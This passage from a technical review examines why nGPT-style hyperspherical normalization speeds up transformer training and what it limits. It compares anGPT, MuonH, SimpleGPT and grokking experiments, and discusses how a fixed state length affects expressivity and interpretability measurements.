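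Unequal vector lengths alone can raise a matrix's condition number. A matrix of two perpendicular vectors with lengths 10 and 1 has a condition number of 10, and normalizing the vectors reduces it to 1. Loshchilov and colleagues therefore normalized the ordinary transformer's vectors after training and measured the condition numbers again. They fell but stayed above nGPT's, so the vectors' directions must account for the remaining gap. For example, two unit vectors with a cosine similarity of 0.9 form a matrix with a condition number of 4.4.

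The model with better conditioning also trains faster in these measurements, but the conditioning may not be the cause. The two models differ in many other ways, including weight decay, which can itself push attention matrices toward low rank. The better conditioning could also be a by-product of whatever speeds up training. An experiment to establish the cause would have to change the condition numbers and keep everything else the same.

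A weight matrix's condition number also differs from that of the training problem, although the two are related. If the loss curves equally in every direction of a square matrix's output, the condition number of the loss's curvature with respect to the matrix's input is the square of the matrix's condition number.

The experiments that led to nGPT give another reason for doubt, because they show that controlling weight norms can speed up training without fixing the conditioning of the attention matrices. Loshchilov had earlier controlled the norm of all the weights together, which sped up training but left the attention matrices poorly conditioned. Normalizing each matrix as a whole did not fix this either. The condition numbers improved only when he and his colleagues normalized the individual vectors within each matrix.

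### Replacing exact lengths with approximate ones

Franke and colleagues tested whether the lengths need to be exact. In their approximately normalized transformer, anGPT, many operations multiply a vector by a constant instead of measuring its length and dividing by it. This is possible because the lengths of random vectors vary little in high dimensions. The length of a vector with 1,024 independent, normally distributed entries typically differs from the average by only about 2%.

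The constants come from the expected length of the output after each operation. Suppose a matrix contains r unit vectors and multiplies a unit-length input with d entries. Each output entry is a cosine with a mean square of 1/d, so the whole output has a length of about √(r/d). Multiplying by √(d/r) brings the length back to about 1. When the MLP expands 1,024 entries to 4,096, the output has a length of about 2, so the constant is ½.

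For the state update, the calculation assumes that the state and the block's output are at right angles, as random vectors nearly are:

‖(1 − α)h + αh_block‖² ≈ (1 − α)² + α² = 1 − 2α + 2α²

With α = 0.25, the new state has a length of 0.79, so multiplying by 1.26 restores it to one. This factor depends on α but not on the token. If a block's output has a cosine similarity of 0.3 with the state, the rescaled state has a length of 1.09 instead of 1. Such errors accumulate over layers, but each update also shrinks the old state, which limits the growth. If every output had a cosine similarity of 0.3 with the state, the length would level off at about 2.2.

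anGPT also treats weights differently. It limits each weight vector to a length of at most one, partly because a vector of fixed length can never be zero. In practice, the average length stayed close to one. The limit applies to the vectors that a matrix compares with its input, whereas nGPT normalizes along the side of the matrix that matches the residual stream. Franke and colleagues also replaced most of nGPT's learned scaling factors with constants. They kept exact normalization for queries, keys and block outputs, because training became unstable when they removed normalization completely.

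In the SlimPajama experiments, anGPT was on average 1.4 times as fast as a transformer with QK normalization, and nGPT was 1.29 times as fast. The two designs performed about equally at the larger token budgets. anGPT added only 2.75% to the time per step, so measured in training time it was 1.36 times as fast as the baseline, compared with 1.18 times for nGPT. After training, the constants can be folded into the weights, and anGPT then runs about as fast as an ordinary transformer.

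Franke and colleagues also compared models from 32 million to 1 billion parameters. Loss fell at nearly the same rate for anGPT and the ordinary transformer as compute increased, so anGPT's advantage was roughly a constant factor over this range.

An ablation tested the effect of individual changes on 0.5-billion-parameter models trained on 10 billion tokens of OpenWebText. The percentages are improvements over an ordinary transformer without QK normalization.

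| Model | Improvement in loss |
|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer with QK normalization | 2.1% |
| nGPT | 3.0% |
| nGPT with a constant factor in place of the state's exact normalization | 3.0% |
| The same, with weight vectors of length at most one | 3.4% |
| anGPT | 3.8% |

Replacing the state's exact normalization with a constant factor made no difference, and relaxing the constraint on the weights lowered the loss. Each figure comes from a single run, so the smaller differences may be noise. The ablation suggests that the state's length does not need to be exactly one. But the constant factor still limits how far the length can drift, so the ablation doesn't show what would happen if the state could grow freely.

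Franke and colleagues also tested LayerNorm Scaling, which targets this growth directly. It divides the normalized input of layer l by √l, which makes the later blocks' outputs smaller and slows the growth of the stream. They added it to an ordinary transformer with QK normalization and tuned the learning rate, but the loss was about the same as without it. Slowing the growth was therefore not enough to produce a gain in this 24-layer model. Growth may do more harm in deeper networks, since the gain Figliolia and Millidge got from their norm-independent design increased with depth.

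### Constraining the weights and leaving the state free

If constrained weights are responsible for the gain, they should also help a model with an ordinary residual stream. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* tests this with a method called Hyperball, which can modify any optimizer:

W ← R · Normalize(W − ηR · Normalize(u))

Here u is the optimizer's proposed update, and Normalize divides a matrix by its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. R is the weight matrix's Frobenius norm at the start of training. The weights and the update therefore both have a fixed size, so the learning rate directly sets how far the weight matrix turns. At η = 0.01, an update at right angles to the weights turns the matrix by 0.57 degrees.

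The constraint is looser than nGPT's because it fixes only the norm of the whole matrix, so the vectors inside can still grow or shrink relative to one another. The model remains a pre-norm transformer with unconstrained hidden states, embeddings and normalization gains. The gains can compensate for the fixed scale of any matrix that follows a normalization layer.

The researchers combined Hyperball with Muon, an optimizer that gives each matrix update roughly equal strength in all directions, to make MuonH. In models with 1.2 billion parameters, Muon with weight decay had a token speedup of about 1.1 times over AdamW, which is Adam with weight decay, and MuonH had a speedup of 1.2 to 1.3 times. Dividing these figures suggests that replacing weight decay with fixed norms made Muon 9–18% faster. MuonH had an advantage with and without QK normalization, and it grew with longer training.

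Results on a public benchmark based on nanoGPT were more mixed. Adam with Hyperball reached the target loss in 4,875 steps, compared with 5,625 for AdamW. MuonH and a tuned Muon with weight decay both took 3,325 steps and ended at almost the same loss.

Fixing the weight norms may help because it controls how far each update rotates the weights, starting from the first step, whereas weight decay takes thousands of steps to reach its equilibrium. nGPT also controls rotation this way, and Hyperball shows that this control does not require a fixed-length hidden state.

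*Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* extends the comparison to larger models, again without constraining the hidden states. At 208 million parameters, with both methods tuned, MuonH reached a validation loss of 2.475, compared with 2.479 for ordinary Muon. The difference is very small, but fixing the norms did no harm, and it made weight decay unnecessary, as in nGPT.

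A larger gain appeared at scale. The researchers tuned each method once on the smallest model, then used scaling rules to set the learning rates of larger models. Their rules for MuonH, called HyperP, lower the learning rate as depth and training length increase. In the largest comparison, at 3.8 billion parameters, ordinary Muon would have needed 1.58 times as much compute to match the loss of MuonH with HyperP. Without HyperP, MuonH did worse than Muon, which would have matched its loss with 0.70 times as much compute.

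The weight constraint was the same in both MuonH runs, so the constraint alone does not determine the result. Much of its value may come from making a good learning rate easier to carry over from small models to large ones. The Muon baseline had its own scaling rules, but the researchers did not retune it at the largest size, and doing so might have narrowed the gap. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, by Wen, Hall and colleagues, compared ten optimizers and identified unequal tuning as one reason claimed speedups of 1.4 to 2 times are hard to trust. Most of the gains discussed here are in that range or below it.

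### Normalizing after every linear map

SimpleGPT fixes neither the state nor the weights. Chen and colleagues place an RMSNorm directly after every matrix multiplication in the attention and MLP blocks:

y = RMSNorm(Wx)

The usual normalization of the block's input is then removed. Doubling either W or x leaves y unchanged, so the scale inside each block is stable even though the scales of W and x are unconstrained. The blocks still add their outputs to the residual stream, which can grow with depth.

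Their theoretical argument also concerns curvature. If the largest curvature of a function is β, gradient descent is stable only at learning rates up to 2/β. Doubling the weights in an ordinary matrix multiplication quadruples the curvature of the loss with respect to the input, which cuts the limit to a quarter. With the added normalization, the size of the weights no longer affects this limit. The argument applies plain gradient descent to the activations, whereas real training updates the weights with Adam, so it is only a rough guide to the best learning rate.

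SimpleGPT tolerated learning rates 3 to 10 times higher than usual. Chen and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model based on Meta's Llama 2 for 60,000 steps, or about 24 billion tokens. SimpleGPT reached a training loss of 2.208, 3.6% lower than the 2.290 reached by the same model with QK normalization. At 1 billion parameters, the loss fell 1.3%, from 2.478 to 2.446. Each training step took about 3% longer for an 8-billion-parameter version.

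The gap at 7 billion parameters grew from 0.062 after 20,000 steps to 0.082 after 60,000, so it was not just an early lead. Still, the model was trained on fewer than four tokens per parameter, far fewer than most language models. The 1-billion-parameter SimpleGPT also beat the baseline at all three learning rates tested, so a higher learning rate cannot explain the whole gain. Chen and colleagues agree that stability is only part of the explanation. They suggest normalizing after each matrix also makes the network more expressive by adding a nonlinear step, but they have not tested this separately.

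SimpleGPT most directly supports the idea that stable scales inside the blocks help. It improves on a baseline that already has QK normalization, without fixing the length of its hidden states or weight vectors.

### Changing one part of nGPT at a time

*Improving Neural Network Training by Decoupling the Magnitude and Direction* (2026) comes closer to isolating the source of nGPT's gain than comparisons between separate designs, which leave many differences uncontrolled. The researchers trained models with 181 million parameters on 25 billion tokens and searched for the best learning rate for each method. Their method, AdamMD, keeps each weight matrix at a fixed Frobenius norm and learns its magnitude separately. They first used it in a transformer with normalization before and after each block, and nGPT outperformed that model. Something in nGPT's architecture therefore seems to help beyond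 the fixed weight norms.

Another experiment kept nGPT's architecture but fixed the norm of each weight matrix instead of each vector. This improved the result, and adding learned magnitudes improved it further. The better condition numbers of the attention matrices had come from normalizing individual vectors, yet the model trained better with the looser constraint. This is more evidence that the condition numbers are not the main source of the gain.

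The researchers believe that much of nGPT's advantage over their first model comes from storing its scaling factors in a way that lets them change faster during training, which the first model did not do. They did not test every difference between the two models, so this remains a hypothesis. If it is right, part of the improvement depends little on the hypersphere, because an ordinary transformer could store the gain parameters of its normalization layers the same way.

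nGPT's architecture has also helped in a different setting: in the hyperspherical flow language model of Deschenaux and Gulcehre, an nGPT-style backbone raised accuracy on GSM8K from 11.1% to 12.4%, although it trained more slowly than the standard one.

*The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026) runs the opposite test, fixing the length of the hidden state and leaving the weights free. It studies grokking, in which a network suddenly begins to generalize long after it has memorized its training examples. The paper reports that weight decay made optimization harder when the state was confined to a sphere. But this result is weak evidence of how fast a large language model learns from varied text.

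The evidence so far suggests that a fixed-length state is not necessary for faster training. MuonH and SimpleGPT both improve on their baselines without one, and anGPT does at least as well as nGPT with a state whose length is only approximately constant. A fixed-length state could still contribute to nGPT's gain, since none of these experiments tests nGPT with only that constraint removed.

A decisive experiment would train four versions of the same language model, covering every combination of fixed or free state length and fixed or free weight norms. All four would need QK normalization, scaling factors that learn at the same speed, and their own search for the best learning rate. If fixing the state's length lowered the loss by a similar amount whether the weight norms were fixed or free, it would help training independently of the weight constraint. If it helped only when the weight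 norms were free, the two constraints would probably provide the same benefit.

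## What a fixed-length state can and cannot represent

The unit-length constraint that speeds up nGPT's training could also limit what the trained network can compute in three ways. The state cannot carry information in its length, a weight vector cannot be zero, and a block cannot produce a small output, because nGPT rescales every output to length one. The first two limits matter little. The third restricts what a block can do, and the learned scaling factors only partly compensate for it.

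### One dimension for the missing length

Fixing the length of a state with 1,024 entries reduces the number of values that can vary independently from 1,024 to 1,023. The state's direction can still encode the information that its length would have carried. Appending the entry √(1 − ‖x‖²) to any vector x of length at most one gives a vector of length one that still contains x. For example, (0.3, 0.4) and (0.6, 0.8), which differ only in length, become (0.3, 0.4, 0.866) and (0.6, 0.8, 0), which point in different directions.

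Theorists use a similar trick to prove what transformers can compute. If each truth value is stored as a single 1 or 0, the vector's length depends on how many values are true, and normalization would distort them. *Tighter Bounds on the Expressivity of Transformer Encoders* (2023) therefore stores true as the pair (1, 0) and false as (0, 1). This doubles the number of entries, but a vector of ten such pairs always has length √10, so normalization can leave the values intact. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026) likewise notes that small changes to its constructions keep layer normalization from affecting the computation.

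Some constructions depend on normalization to remove a common factor from a vector's coordinates. For example, two tokens may both store a count of 6, one as (0.3, 0.05) and the other as (0.06, 0.01), because each has averaged over a different number of earlier tokens. After normalization, both vectors are (0.986, 0.164), so the network can detect that the counts match.

These proofs concern ordinary layer normalization and do not cover unit-length weight vectors or nGPT's update rule. The survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) warns that normalization can drastically change what a transformer can express, depending on how theorists model it. The proofs show only that suitable weights exist, not that training finds them. They do support the narrower claim that fixing the length of a state requires extra dimensions but does not lose information.

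### Weight vectors that cannot be zero

In an ordinary transformer, training can switch off part of a block by shrinking its weights to zero. Unit-length weights rule this out, which is one reason Franke and colleagues relaxed the constraint in anGPT.

nGPT can get the same effect in other ways. A zero in s_u silences a hidden unit of the MLP, and a zero in s_qk removes one entry from the comparison of queries and keys. Attention's values have no such factor, but two of their entries can cancel. If both entries read the same direction from the state and write in opposite directions, they contribute nothing. If they write in nearly opposite directions, they contribute a little. The price is that two entries do the work of one.

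Trained models seem to benefit little from short weight vectors, since those in anGPT stayed close to length one on average even though they could shrink.

### Bounded logits and confidence

Without the logit scale s_z, the correct token's probability could never exceed about 0.00023 in a vocabulary of 32,000, and even that would require all the other tokens to share a single embedding. With a scale of s, a token that has cosine c with the state can do much better. If the other V − 1 tokens have cosine 0, its probability is

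p = e^(sc) / (e^(sc) + V − 1)

Solving for the cosine gives

c = [ln(V − 1) + ln(p / (1 − p))] / s

The average scale in the trained 0.5-billion-parameter model was 60.8. At that scale, a probability of 90% requires a cosine of (10.37 + 2.20)/60.8, or about 0.21.

| Probability | Cosine needed | Angle between state and embedding |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.171 | 80.2° |
| 90% | 0.207 | 78.1° |
| 99% | 0.246 | 75.7° |
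| 99.9% | 0.284 | 73.5° |

A change of about seven degrees in the state's direction takes a prediction from even odds to near certainty, and the state never has to be close to the embedding of the token it predicts.

In a real model the other cosines are not zero. If they are distributed like the cosines of random vectors with 1,024 entries, a token needs a cosine of about 0.24 to reach a probability of 90%. Loshchilov and colleagues found that nGPT's embeddings form clusters, so related tokens will often have high cosines at the same time. But a small difference is enough to separate two tokens, since a token whose cosine is 0.036 higher than another's is nine times as likely.

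With s_z, the output layer can express everything that an ordinary one can. An ordinary transformer also normalizes its final state, and *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning* (2025) proves that this bounds what the model can output. Lengthening the residual stream vector therefore cannot make an ordinary model's prediction more confident either. The only remaining difference is that an ordinary model's output embeddings can have any length, and s_z restores this freedom by multiplying each unit vector by a learned number.

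In both designs, the state's direction must therefore determine how confident a prediction is. One way to do this is to reserve a direction at right angles to all the output embeddings. Turning the state toward that direction shrinks every logit by the same factor. For instance, a 45-degree turn would reduce a 99% prediction to about 55%.

Attention scores have a similar bound. At the starting scale of 8, a key that matches the query perfectly gets only 8.5% of the attention if the other 32,000 keys are at right angles to the query. After training, s_qk averages about 1.5. If every entry had that value, the scale would be 18 and the matching key would get more than 99.9%. Ordinary transformers with QK normalization have the same kind of bound.

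### Updates that cannot be small

An ordinary block can leave the state almost unchanged by returning a vector close to zero, as an MLP block that responds to French text can do for an English sentence. In nGPT, an output of length 0.001 has the same effect as an output of length 10 in the same direction, because Norm rescales both to length one.

No paper seems to spell out the consequence, but it follows from the update rule. With a single step size α and a normalized block output b, the state before the final normalization is

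(1 − α)h + αb

This vector points along h only if b lies on the same line as h, so the block can leave the state unchanged only by returning the state's own direction or, if α is below 0.5, the opposite direction. If α has a separate positive value for each dimension, at most one output other than h leaves the state unchanged.

Small updates are almost as demanding. In the trained 0.5-billion-parameter model, α averaged about 0.25 for attention. At that value, an output at right angles to the state turns it by 18.4 degrees. To keep the turn below 1 degree, the output must lie within 4 degrees of the state or within 2 degrees of its opposite. Unrelated vectors with 1,024 entries are almost always close to perpendicular, so a block would almost never produce such an output by chance.

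One way for a block to turn the state less is to mix a copy of the state into its output. Suppose the block would otherwise output a unit vector w at right angles to the state h. If it returns Norm(3h + w) instead, the state turns by 4.6 degrees rather than 18.4. Attention can produce the copy through heads that attend to the current token, and the MLP can approximate it with some of its hidden units. Either way, copying uses capacity that an ordinary block could use for something else.

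A block could also write in a direction that no later block reads. This adds no misleading information, but it uses up part of the state's fixed length, so everything else in the state gets smaller. The exception is when α is zero in one dimension and equal in all the others, and the state has no component in that dimension. The block can then put its entire output there without changing the state. Whether trained models do any of these things is an open question.

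*Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (2025) proves that if a block's output passes through a normalization without a trainable scale, changing the block's weights can change the normalized output only by a bounded amount. In nGPT, two normalized outputs can never be more than 2 apart. The restriction derived above applies instead to small updates.

The closest published analysis comes from Karagodin, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Normalization in Attention Dynamics*, who treat tokens as particles moving on a sphere and normalization as a control on their speed. Let A be attention's output for a token, A⊥ the part of it at right angles to the state, and r the state's length. The state's direction then changes at the rate

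pre-norm: A⊥ / r

nGPT: α A⊥ / ‖A‖

If A becomes ten times shorter, the pre-norm update also becomes ten times smaller, while the nGPT update stays the same.

Karagodin and colleagues consider this an advantage early in the network. Suppose a head spreads its attention evenly over 1,000 tokens whose values are random unit vectors. The values mostly cancel, leaving an average with a length of about 0.03. Adding this average to a state of length one would turn the state by less than 2 degrees. nGPT first scales the average to length one, so with α = 0.25 the state turns by about 18 degrees. Early layers therefore have a large effect from the start of training. But normalization amplifies whatever remains after the values cancel, useful or not.

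According to the same analysis, attention in later layers risks pulling the tokens' directions so close together that the network can no longer tell the tokens apart. In a pre-norm model, the growing length r slows this merging, and its rate eventually falls with the cube of depth. In nGPT with a constant α, the tokens approach one another exponentially. If α fell in inverse proportion to depth, nGPT's rate would match the pre-norm model's. The growth of the stream makes late layers less effective, but it also helps keep tokens distinct, and nGPT has to learn values of α that do the same.

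The analysis leaves out MLP blocks and uses identity matrices for queries, keys and values, so its rates do not apply to trained models. The difference between the two formulas is more general, because it comes from where each design normalizes.

### What the scaling factors restore

Shigida and colleagues write that nGPT's trainable scale parameters "ensure no loss in expressivity", but they don't prove it. The claim holds exactly for the output layer.

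Ordinary blocks get little information about the length of their input, which also supports the claim. *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) states the known result that layer normalization maps every input onto an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere whose shape depends on the learned gains. If no block has access to the length, removing it seems harmless.

But the length of an ordinary stream also determines how far the next output turns it, so the same output turns a long stream less than a short one. nGPT's scaling factors cannot reproduce this, because they are fixed after training and are the same for every token. α can make a layer's updates smaller for all tokens, but not for one token alone. To turn one token's state less than another's, the block has to adjust the direction of its output, for example by including more of the state in it.

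The scaling factors alone cannot replace everything length can do, so in that sense the claim that nothing is lost is too strong. But a somewhat wider network could plausibly do the same job using directions.

It is unclear how much the missing token-by-token control matters. Guda's measurements suggest that lengths within a layer are usually similar, which would mean that ordinary models make little use of that control. But Vardhan and Teja found that one model got much worse at subject-verb agreement when they disturbed the length, so that model did rely on it. Figliolia and Millidge regard the dependence on length as a defect.

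### What the memory-capacity results show

Loshchilov and colleagues cite two studies of associative memory as evidence that a hypersphere increases what a network can represent. Both concern modern Hopfield networks, which store patterns and use a softmax, much as attention does, to retrieve the one that best matches a cue.

*Provably Optimal Memory Capacity for Modern Hopfield Models* (Hu, Wu and Liu, 2024) proves that a version of modern Hopfield networks reaches its highest capacity when the stored patterns form an optimal spherical code, an arrangement of points on a sphere that keeps the closest pair as far apart as possible. Loshchilov and colleagues summarize the result as showing that mapping to the hypersphere makes representation learning provably optimal for any dataset.

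That summary goes further than the theorem. Optimal capacity requires the points to be well spread over a sphere, and fixing their length puts them on a sphere but does not spread them out. nGPT's embeddings form clusters, which may well be good for language, where related words should have related vectors. The theorem is also about how many patterns a memory can store and retrieve, and does not compare a residual stream of fixed length with one whose length can vary.

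*Hopfield Networks is All You Need* (2020) proves that a network can store at least 2^(2(d−1)) patterns with d entries each, if the patterns lie on a sphere of radius 2√(d − 1) and the softmax's scale is 1. For d = 64, the size of an attention head in nGPT, a pattern's dot product with itself is then 252, whereas the largest score in nGPT's attention is 8 at the start of training and about 18 at the typical trained value of s_qk. If the patterns had length one and the softmax's scale stayed at 1, the proof's condition would fail even for two patterns. A unit sphere can have the same capacity only if a scaling factor makes up for the smaller radius.

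### A test on arithmetic and permutations

The most direct experiment on a fixed-length state is *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking*, by the independent researcher Alper Yildirim. It tests whether removing length changes grokking, or delayed generalization. Yildirim trained one-layer transformers with 128-dimensional states on three tasks:

- adding two numbers modulo 113, which means keeping only the remainder after division by 113
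- multiplying two numbers modulo 113
- composing two permutations of five elements, which means finding the single rearrangement that has the same effect as one rearrangement followed by another

Each model trained on 30% of all possible pairs and was tested on the remaining 70%. In the spherical version, the code normalizes the state before each block and after each addition. It also normalizes the output embeddings and multiplies the logits by a fixed scale of 10.

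The table gives the average number of epochs (passes over the training data) before each model generalized. For multiplication, generalizing means reaching 95% test accuracy. Each entry covers ten random seeds, all of which succeeded except where noted in the table.

| Task and learning rate | LayerNorm | RMSNorm | Spherical, no weight decay | Spherical, weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, 0.0001 | 54,160 | 51,240 | 2,480 | 2,400 |
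| Addition, 0.0006 | 7,800 | 7,300 | 820 | 1,560 |
| Multiplication | 28,220 | 31,360 | 2,200 | 2,320 |
| Permutations, 0.001 | 39,900 (8 of 10 seeds) | 38,250 (8 of 10 seeds) | No seed succeeded | No seed succeeded |

On addition and multiplication, the spherical models' training and test accuracy rose together from the start, so they had no separate memorization phase and no delay before generalizing. The comparison is cleanest on multiplication, because the ordinary models there also had normalized output embeddings and a fixed logit scale. On addition, normalizing only the output embeddings of the LayerNorm model did not remove the delay.

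Networks that learn modular addition usually do so with a Fourier circuit, which places the numbers around a circle. With 113 numbers, each step is 3.19 degrees, so 5 lies at 15.9 degrees and 7 at 22.3. Adding the angles gives 38.2 degrees, the position of 12. Sums above 112 wrap around. For example, 60 + 60 gives 382.3 degrees, which is the same position as 22.3 degrees, or 7. A network uses several circles, each with a different step size. Multiplication works the same way, because every nonzero number modulo 113 is a power of one suitable number, and multiplying powers means adding their exponents.

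All points on a circle are the same distance from its center, so a fixed-length state can represent this solution without losing information. Yildirim checked that the fast models had found it. Keeping only the five strongest frequencies in the addition models preserved 99.96% accuracy for the spherical model and 99.98% for LayerNorm. The strongest frequency explained up to about 63% of the variance in the spherical model's MLP activations without weight decay, compared with about 54% for LayerNorm. With weight decay, it explained at most 29% in the spherical model, so that model's circuit was much less concentrated on a single frequency.

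When Yildirim kept the state's length but forced the attention heads to weight all tokens equally, the LayerNorm model still learned addition without delay on all ten seeds. The state's length is thus only one source of excess freedom, which fits his conclusion that removing length and equalizing attention work independently.

On permutations, the spherical models memorized the training set perfectly, but their test accuracy stayed near chance (0.8%) for all 100,000 epochs. Forcing equal attention weights did not help. In those runs, with five seeds each, the ordinary models' peak test accuracy averaged 99.1% and 99.7%, while the spherical models' averaged 2.4% without weight decay and 2.8% with it.

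Yildirim's explanation is that the sphere suits tasks whose solutions lie on circles. Permutations are different because the order in which they are applied matters. For example, swapping the first two elements and then rearranging the last four can give a different result from rearranging the last four first. Earlier studies found that networks solve the permutation task with more complex, discrete structures.

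However, the failure does not show that a fixed-length state cannot represent the solution. One can write any permutation of five elements as a five-by-five table with a single 1 in each row and column. Every such table, read as a vector of 25 entries, has length √5, so all 120 permutations lie on a sphere. The logit scale was not an obstacle either. In 128 dimensions, the output embeddings can all be at right angles to one another, and a state with a cosine of 1 to the correct answer's embedding then gives that answer a probability of over 99%.

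The more likely obstacle is learning. Yildirim tested the permutation task at a single learning rate, because no model of either kind had learned it within 100,000 epochs at the lower rates used for addition. The spherical models may need a different rate or more time, since one successful RMSNorm run took 91,600 epochs. Still, the ordinary models learned the task on 16 of 20 seeds and the spherical ones on none of 20, so the constraint clearly hurt performance under these conditions.

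### From toy tasks to language models

Unlike nGPT, Yildirim's architecture leaves its weights unconstrained, adds each block's full output to the state, and has neither step sizes nor learned scaling factors. It also does not normalize block outputs, so a block can return a vector near zero and leave the state almost unchanged. The failure on permutations therefore cannot come from the ban on small updates or zero weights, and the experiment does not measure how much those restrictions hurt performance.

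Yildirim argues that nGPT succeeds on language because its learned factors let it work around the spherical constraint where it does not suit the task. Ablations by Loshchilov and colleagues cast some doubt on this, because the loss rose by only 0.4% when they fixed s_qk, s_u and s_ν and learned a single number for the logit scale. The step sizes are then the main remaining candidate for such a workaround, but they change only how far the state moves, not its length.

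The permutation models were also trained very differently from language models. They trained on the same 4,320 examples up to 100,000 times and had to learn one exact rule. Language models have dozens of layers, train on most of their text at most a few times, and learn many loose regularities at once. On such text, nGPT's loss has matched or beaten the ordinary transformer's, so a fixed length evidently does no general harm.

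A model could still be weak at a narrow skill without much change in its average loss. Composing permutations is an abstract version of tracking which cup hides a ball after a series of swaps, and text that requires such tracking is too rare to affect the loss much. Training nGPT itself on permutations, with and without its learned factors, would show whether it shares the weakness. No published study seems to have done this.

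## Reading directions and layer updates when the length is fixed

Analysts study a trained network's internal states to find out what it computes. Fixing the length of these states, as nGPT does, makes some measurements simpler, whatever the network has learned. It makes others harder, because a 24-layer model rescales its state 48 times, once after every block, instead of keeping a running sum.

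### Measurements on one scale

Suppose an analyst has a unit vector f for some feature, such as positive sentiment. In nGPT, the dot product f·h is the cosine of the angle between the feature and the state, at every layer and for every token. A dot product of 0.3 means that the state lies 72.5 degrees from the feature. A cosine of 0.3 is about ten times the typical cosine between unrelated vectors with 1,024 entries.

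An analyst can get the same cosine from an ordinary model by dividing by the state's norm, though this division matters more in some models than in others. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, measured norms three quarters of the way through seven open models. At the last token of a prompt, the standard deviation of the norm was 6% to 9% of its mean in the Llama and Qwen models but 53% in Gemma 2 9B. Across all prompt tokens, the standard deviation was at least 100% of the mean in every model, partly because the first token often has a very unusual norm.

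Scaling hidden states to length one seems to lose little information about simple concepts. Aparin and Gaintseva trained linear probes, which classify using a weighted sum of their inputs, to detect truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity. On the truthfulness data, a probe on Llama 3.1 8B was 81.6% accurate with the raw state, 81.1% with the state scaled to length one and 53.8% with only the state's original length.

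nGPT also removes a complication that dividing by the norm does not. In an ordinary model, each RMSNorm has its own learned gains, so different blocks read differently stretched copies of the same state. Gains of 2 and 0.5 turn (0.6, 0.8) into (1.2, 0.4), which points 35 degrees away from the original. Analysts can fold the gains into the weights that follow, but they have to do so separately for every block. In nGPT, all blocks read the same unit vector, and the cosine between the state and a weight vector is the number the block itself computes before applying its scaling factors.

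The same simplification applies to the logit lens, a method that compares an intermediate state with the output embeddings to see which token the model would predict if it stopped there. *VISIT* (2023) gives the formula for an ordinary model, where the intermediate state must first go through the final normalization layer, which was fitted during training to the last layer's states. nGPT has no such layer, so the lens applies the model's usual output step directly to the intermediate state.

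The cosines are often more informative than the probabilities. Suppose the cosine with one token's embedding rises from 0.05 to 0.12 and then to 0.21 over several layers. With a logit scale of 60.8, a vocabulary of 32,000 and cosines of zero for all other tokens, that token's probability rises from 0.07% to 4% and then to 92%. The probabilities make the change look sudden, although the state has turned toward the token at a fairly steady pace.

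Intermediate layers may represent predictions in different directions from the last layer, even when the final normalization is removed. According to *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023), the logit lens on ordinary models is biased toward some tokens until the end of the network. The tuned lens corrects this with a learned transformation for each layer. nGPT might also need these transformations, because its input and output embeddings are separate tables and nothing in the architecture makes the layers between them use the same directions.

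An analyst can also calculate the angle of each update from the dot product of the states before and after it. With the 24-layer model's average step sizes of 0.25 for attention and 0.37 for the MLP, an output at right angles to the state turns it by 18.4 and 30.4 degrees respectively. Adding these angles gives the total amount of turning, which can be much larger than the angle between the first and last states. Over 24 layers the total would be about 1,170 degrees, but the final state would be only about 90 degrees from where it started, because each turn goes in a new direction.

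### Splitting the final state into contributions

Like an ordinary stream, which *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* (2025) describes as a "direct sum of component updates", the final state of nGPT is a sum, but its terms have unequal weights. With a single step size per block, update number l is

h_l = c_l [(1 − α_l) h_(l−1) + α_l b_l]

Here b_l is the block's output, already normalized, and c_l is the factor that brings the result back to length one. If θ_l is the angle between the old state and the output,

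c_l = 1 / √((1 − α_l)² + α_l² + 2α_l(1 − α_l) cos θ_l)

Substituting each state into the next update gives, after N updates,

h_N = w_0 h_0 + w_1 b_1 + … + w_N b_N

where

w_0 = the product of c_k(1 − α_k) over all updates

w_l = c_l α_l × the product of c_k(1 − α_k) over the updates after l

This decomposition is exact, but it requires recording one factor c per update and token, or 48 numbers per token in a 24-layer model. A large c means a block is erasing what earlier blocks wrote. At α = 0.25, c is 1 if the block's output points the same way as the state, 1.26 if it is at right angles and 2 if it points the opposite way.

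If each block's output is at right angles to the current state, the attention update multiplies everything already in the state by 1.265 × 0.75 = 0.949, and the MLP update multiplies it by 1.369 × 0.63 = 0.862. One layer therefore multiplies all earlier weights by 0.818. After 24 layers, the embedding's weight is 0.818²⁴, or 0.8%.

An ordinary model of the same depth adds the embedding and 48 block outputs, 49 vectors in total. If they have the same length and are at right angles to one another, their sum is √49 = 7 times as long as each one, and the final normalization gives each a weight of one seventh.

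| Contribution | Weight in nGPT | Weight in an equal sum |
|---|---|---|
| MLP, layer 24 | 0.506 | 0.143 |
| Attention, layer 24 | 0.273 | 0.143 |
| MLP, layer 19 | 0.186 | 0.143 |
| MLP, layer 12 | 0.045 | 0.143 |
| MLP, layer 1 | 0.005 | 0.143 |
| Embedding | 0.008 | 0.143 |

When the contributions are at right angles, the squares of their weights add up to one. In the nGPT column, the last five layers then account for 87% of that total, and the embedding and first twelve layers together account for less than 1%.

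Treating an ordinary transformer's state as an equal sum of layer outputs overstates the contrast with nGPT, because those outputs tend to get longer with depth. In GPT-2 XL, the norm grows by about 4.5% per layer, so the relative weight of an early state is multiplied by about 0.957 at each layer and would be 35% of its original value after 24 layers. This decline is still far slower than in nGPT.

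Older content also fades in post-norm transformers, which predate nGPT. *Understanding the Difficulty of Training Transformers* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2020) writes their states as weighted sums and finds that recent outputs have larger weights because they have gone through fewer normalizations. A post-norm network with N blocks normalizes the output of block k about N − k times, according to *ResiDual* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). With plain addition and equal lengths, each normalization divides older content by √2, so a layer with two blocks halves it, and 24 layers leave less than one ten-millionth of it. Older content fades much more slowly in nGPT because of its learned step sizes.

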